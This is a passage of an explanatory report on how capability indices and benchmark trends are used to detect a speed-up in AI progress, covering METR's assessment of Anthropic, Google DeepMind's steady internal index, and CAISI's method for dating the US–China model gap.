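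Cotra argues that researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If each contributes 0.5 to a year's progress of 1, and training runs keep growing at the same rate, doubling progress means tripling the contribution of better methods from 0.5 to 1.5. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of research labour when computing power for experiments is fixed, so tripling that rate takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

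Her range is 4 to 9 times at the start of a speed-up, and perhaps 10 times after several months, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. A doubled slope, if reliable, would therefore be a sign of very large changes inside a company.

### Detecting a change of pace

To test whether their index could detect a speed-up, Ho and colleagues simulated models that improved steadily and then suddenly began to improve faster, while benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. They fitted the index to the simulated scores, then fitted two straight lines to the index values of the best models, using a computer to choose where the slope changed. They counted a detection if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

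With moderate noise, and when every model sped up, the method detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months and took about as long to detect a fourfold or eightfold one. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The method was also 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did, so a speed-up at one company would be harder to see in an index of the whole industry.

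The method also found speed-ups in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such situations, it would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones (0.38 × 90). An alarm should therefore raise the forecaster's probability from 10% to only 23%, or to 44% at the lowest false-alarm rate.

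The main difficulty is that the records are short. If an index rises by 15 points a year and each model's value has a standard error of 1.5 points, the true gain over six months is 7.5 points, but the measured gain between the first and last models has a standard error of √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points. About 95% of measured gains would fall between 3.3 and 11.7 points, so the pace could appear to have halved or risen by half when nothing had changed. Over two years, the same range of errors would change the apparent pace by at most about 14%. A forecaster who wants early warning has to accept many false alarms, and Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging possible speed-ups that other evidence can confirm or rule out.

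### The disputed rise of 2024

On real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8–10 ECI points a year to 16–20. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the 2 that Ho and colleagues required for a detection, but the difference is meaningless with this much noise. In METR's original time-horizon study, the doubling time of the time horizon also seemed to fall in 2024, from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up.

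Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, although the break came several months before the first one. Epoch AI examined this in April 2026 using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data, mainly over the following six months.

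Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate precisely. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best.

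A one-time jump in an index can be mistaken for a steeper slope. If an index gains 8 points a year and also jumps once by 8 points, it gains 24 points over the two years around the jump. This looks like a 1.5-fold speed-up, but the index still gains only 8 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope, so extending the steepest part of the chart would treat a one-time gain as if it happened every year.

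Sceptics think changes in the tests could explain much of the rise. From 2024 on, developers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The sceptics calculate that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on extreme values.

The ECI equation gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks do not distort the index by themselves. But the penalty could distort it by making the fitted slopes too similar. If the newer benchmarks are really twice as steep as the older ones and the fit makes them only 1.5 times as steep, the equation overstates gains on the newer ones by a factor of 2/1.5 = 1.33.

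A change in the benchmarks' subject matter could have a larger effect. Suppose models gain 10 points a year in knowledge and 20 in reasoning, both at constant rates. An index that is 80% knowledge rises by 12 points a year. If new benchmarks make it 80% reasoning, it rises by 18 points a year, although neither ability is improving faster. The same thing happens when companies' revenues are combined. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth therefore speeds up as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company grows faster than before.

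The sceptics believe that METR's time horizon has a similar flaw. The shortest tasks in METR's suite are single actions, while longer ones require many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a task with 20 actions rises from 36% (0.95^20) to 54% (0.97^20). METR's formula gives each AI one slope for both kinds of task, so it can't allow for the larger gain on long tasks. Progress would appear to speed up when models had mastered the single actions and started to succeed at longer tasks. The share of tasks that the best models pass does start to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly the share of the suite made up of the shortest tasks. The ECI and the time horizon might therefore agree because both began to rely on tests of multi-step work at about the same time.

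Epoch AI's cross-checks do not settle the dispute. WeirdML kept the same tasks throughout, so the sceptics would expect its trend to be a straight line. Epoch AI instead explains the straight line by noting that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained their models. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to see. The mathematics index is better evidence for a real speed-up because it uses individual questions and gives each one its own slope. However, only one of its main benchmarks, MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set), is from before 2024.

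Better data could settle the matter. The most useful test would be to give models from before and after 2024 the same set of questions, ranging from easy to very hard, in subjects other than mathematics and programming. Epoch AI says its analysis is limited mainly by the shortage of benchmarks that cover enough generations of models. Evaluators could also run recent models with reasoning switched off on tests that have not changed. If reasoning caused the rise, the scores should fall back towards the old trend. An index that reports abilities separately could show whether progress in any one of them sped up or whether the mixture of abilities changed.

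The dispute hardly matters for a forecast of next year's ECI, because the newer benchmarks are still in the index and the steeper trend has continued, but it matters a great deal for the claim that AI ability in general began to improve twice as fast. The cause also affects how long the faster pace should last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, attributed horizon growth of about tenfold a year to developers' rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November still implies tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

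### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's search for a more recent speed-up at one company, Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

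METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the wide range or that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

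The main public evidence is the slope of AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Analysis of AECI | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would be a reason to prefer a number below 1.9. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the most recent scores harder to measure, and those scores matter most for judging whether progress is speeding up.

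The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single step up at Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single step much less plausible.

The public ECI shows no sign of a second doubling. Its best score has risen by about 17 points a year since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, within the range of 16 to 20 points a year that followed the 2024 break. A second doubling would have meant at least 32 points a year. This doesn't contradict METR, because the ECI covers only released models, from across the industry, but a forecaster who watched the public index would have missed the speed-up at Anthropic.

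METR's baseline also begins only a month before the disputed break. If both speed-ups are real, and Anthropic followed the general trend in 2024, it is now improving its models about four times as fast as before that break. If the 2024 speed-up came mostly from new benchmarks, the baseline is too steep and the recent speed-up could be larger than METR thinks. It could instead be smaller if Anthropic's mix of benchmarks has changed again since October 2025.

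### What caused the speed-up at Anthropic

A steeper slope in an index does not show why progress sped up. One early suggested cause was model size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If a larger model caused the jump, later progress might return to a slower pace. METR has since said it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the overall speed-up.

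METR's guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up is much harder to check. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the speed-up, in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the slope, within limits, but have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the explanation. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers can at least know what is missing.

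Other public evidence points in the same direction but gives no firm number. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes that this code was as good and concise as the older code and infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Staff have informally reported that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

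Anthropic's threshold reduces this uncertainty to a yes-or-no question. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

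In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought it already had.

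An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide for any analysis of AECI to show whether the true ratio is 1.97 or 2.03. If the true ratio is exactly 2, a company that takes precautions only once its best estimate passes 2 has about an even chance of acting too late. It would be safer to act when a ratio of 2 is reasonably likely, which it already is on METR's interval.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

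Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, above the trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covers the report.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
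| Index | AECI, from internal and external benchmarks | An internal capability index |
| Who assessed the trend | METR, with access to internal data | The company itself |
| Recent trend | About 1.9 times the earlier slope | Steady, with one model above the line |
| Other evidence | Interviews and data on compute, staff and AI use, much of it redacted | About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute |
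| Main explanation for recent gains | AI assistance | More computing power and organisational investment |

Both conclusions could be right. The companies may differ in how much their researchers rely on AI, or in how far computing power limits their experiments. But the slopes of their indices can't be compared directly, because each company chooses its own benchmarks. An index with more coding tasks would probably rise faster than one with more tests of vision or factual knowledge, even for the same models.

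If a company's index had been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubled three months ago, its newest model would be about 4 points above the old trend. A one-off increase in computing power could produce the same score. DeepMind chose the second explanation for Gemini 4 Argon, while METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause at Anthropic. Both conclusions required information from outside the index. The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations, since a one-off increase would leave them on a line parallel to the old trend, while a lasting speed-up would put each further above it.

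The share of code changes that need a person is also weak evidence about speed. A person might contribute a full day's work to a change or a single sentence of instruction, and the 88% includes both. DeepMind's own account has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *The News International*. He may have used the term more loosely than the October report did, or the lab's view may have changed within a month. Since DeepMind assessed itself, a METR-style review of its data would be more informative than either statement.

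### How the US government dates the gap with China

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses the same kind of index to compare American and Chinese models on one scale. It describes its method as inspired by item response theory. CAISI (2026) used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later used item response theory again to assess another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

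On CAISI's scale, a gain of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If the leading model has a 50% chance on some task, a model 400 points behind has odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. To express a gap in months, analysts find the date when the frontier was at the weaker model's level, so the result depends on how fast the leading American models have improved. If the frontier gains 600 points a year, a 400-point gap is eight months. If the frontier then speeds up to 1,200 points a year, the same 400 points eventually equal four months. China could therefore seem to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, even though the difference in ability had not changed.

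A percentage gap has a different problem, which is that the number of months it represents depends on the benchmark. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The following table converts the 6% gap to months using two slopes from the ECI and assuming that the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year.

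| Leader's score | Score 6% lower | Gap with a slope of 0.21 | Gap with a slope of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 97% | 91% | 4 months | 11 months |

A 6% shortfall can therefore be consistent with CAISI's eight-month gap, and it will tend to shrink as both countries' models saturate a benchmark, whether or not the Chinese models are catching up. CAISI's scale avoids this shrinkage if its curve is right. But developers can also train for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

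The gap is less certain for specific skills. CAISI placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a separate cybersecurity scale using results from only one benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve turning software flaws into working attacks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore gives Kimi a wider confidence interval than the other models, which were scored on more tasks covering more kinds of cyber skill. The interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for how Kimi would perform on the hacking skills that ExploitBench doesn't test.
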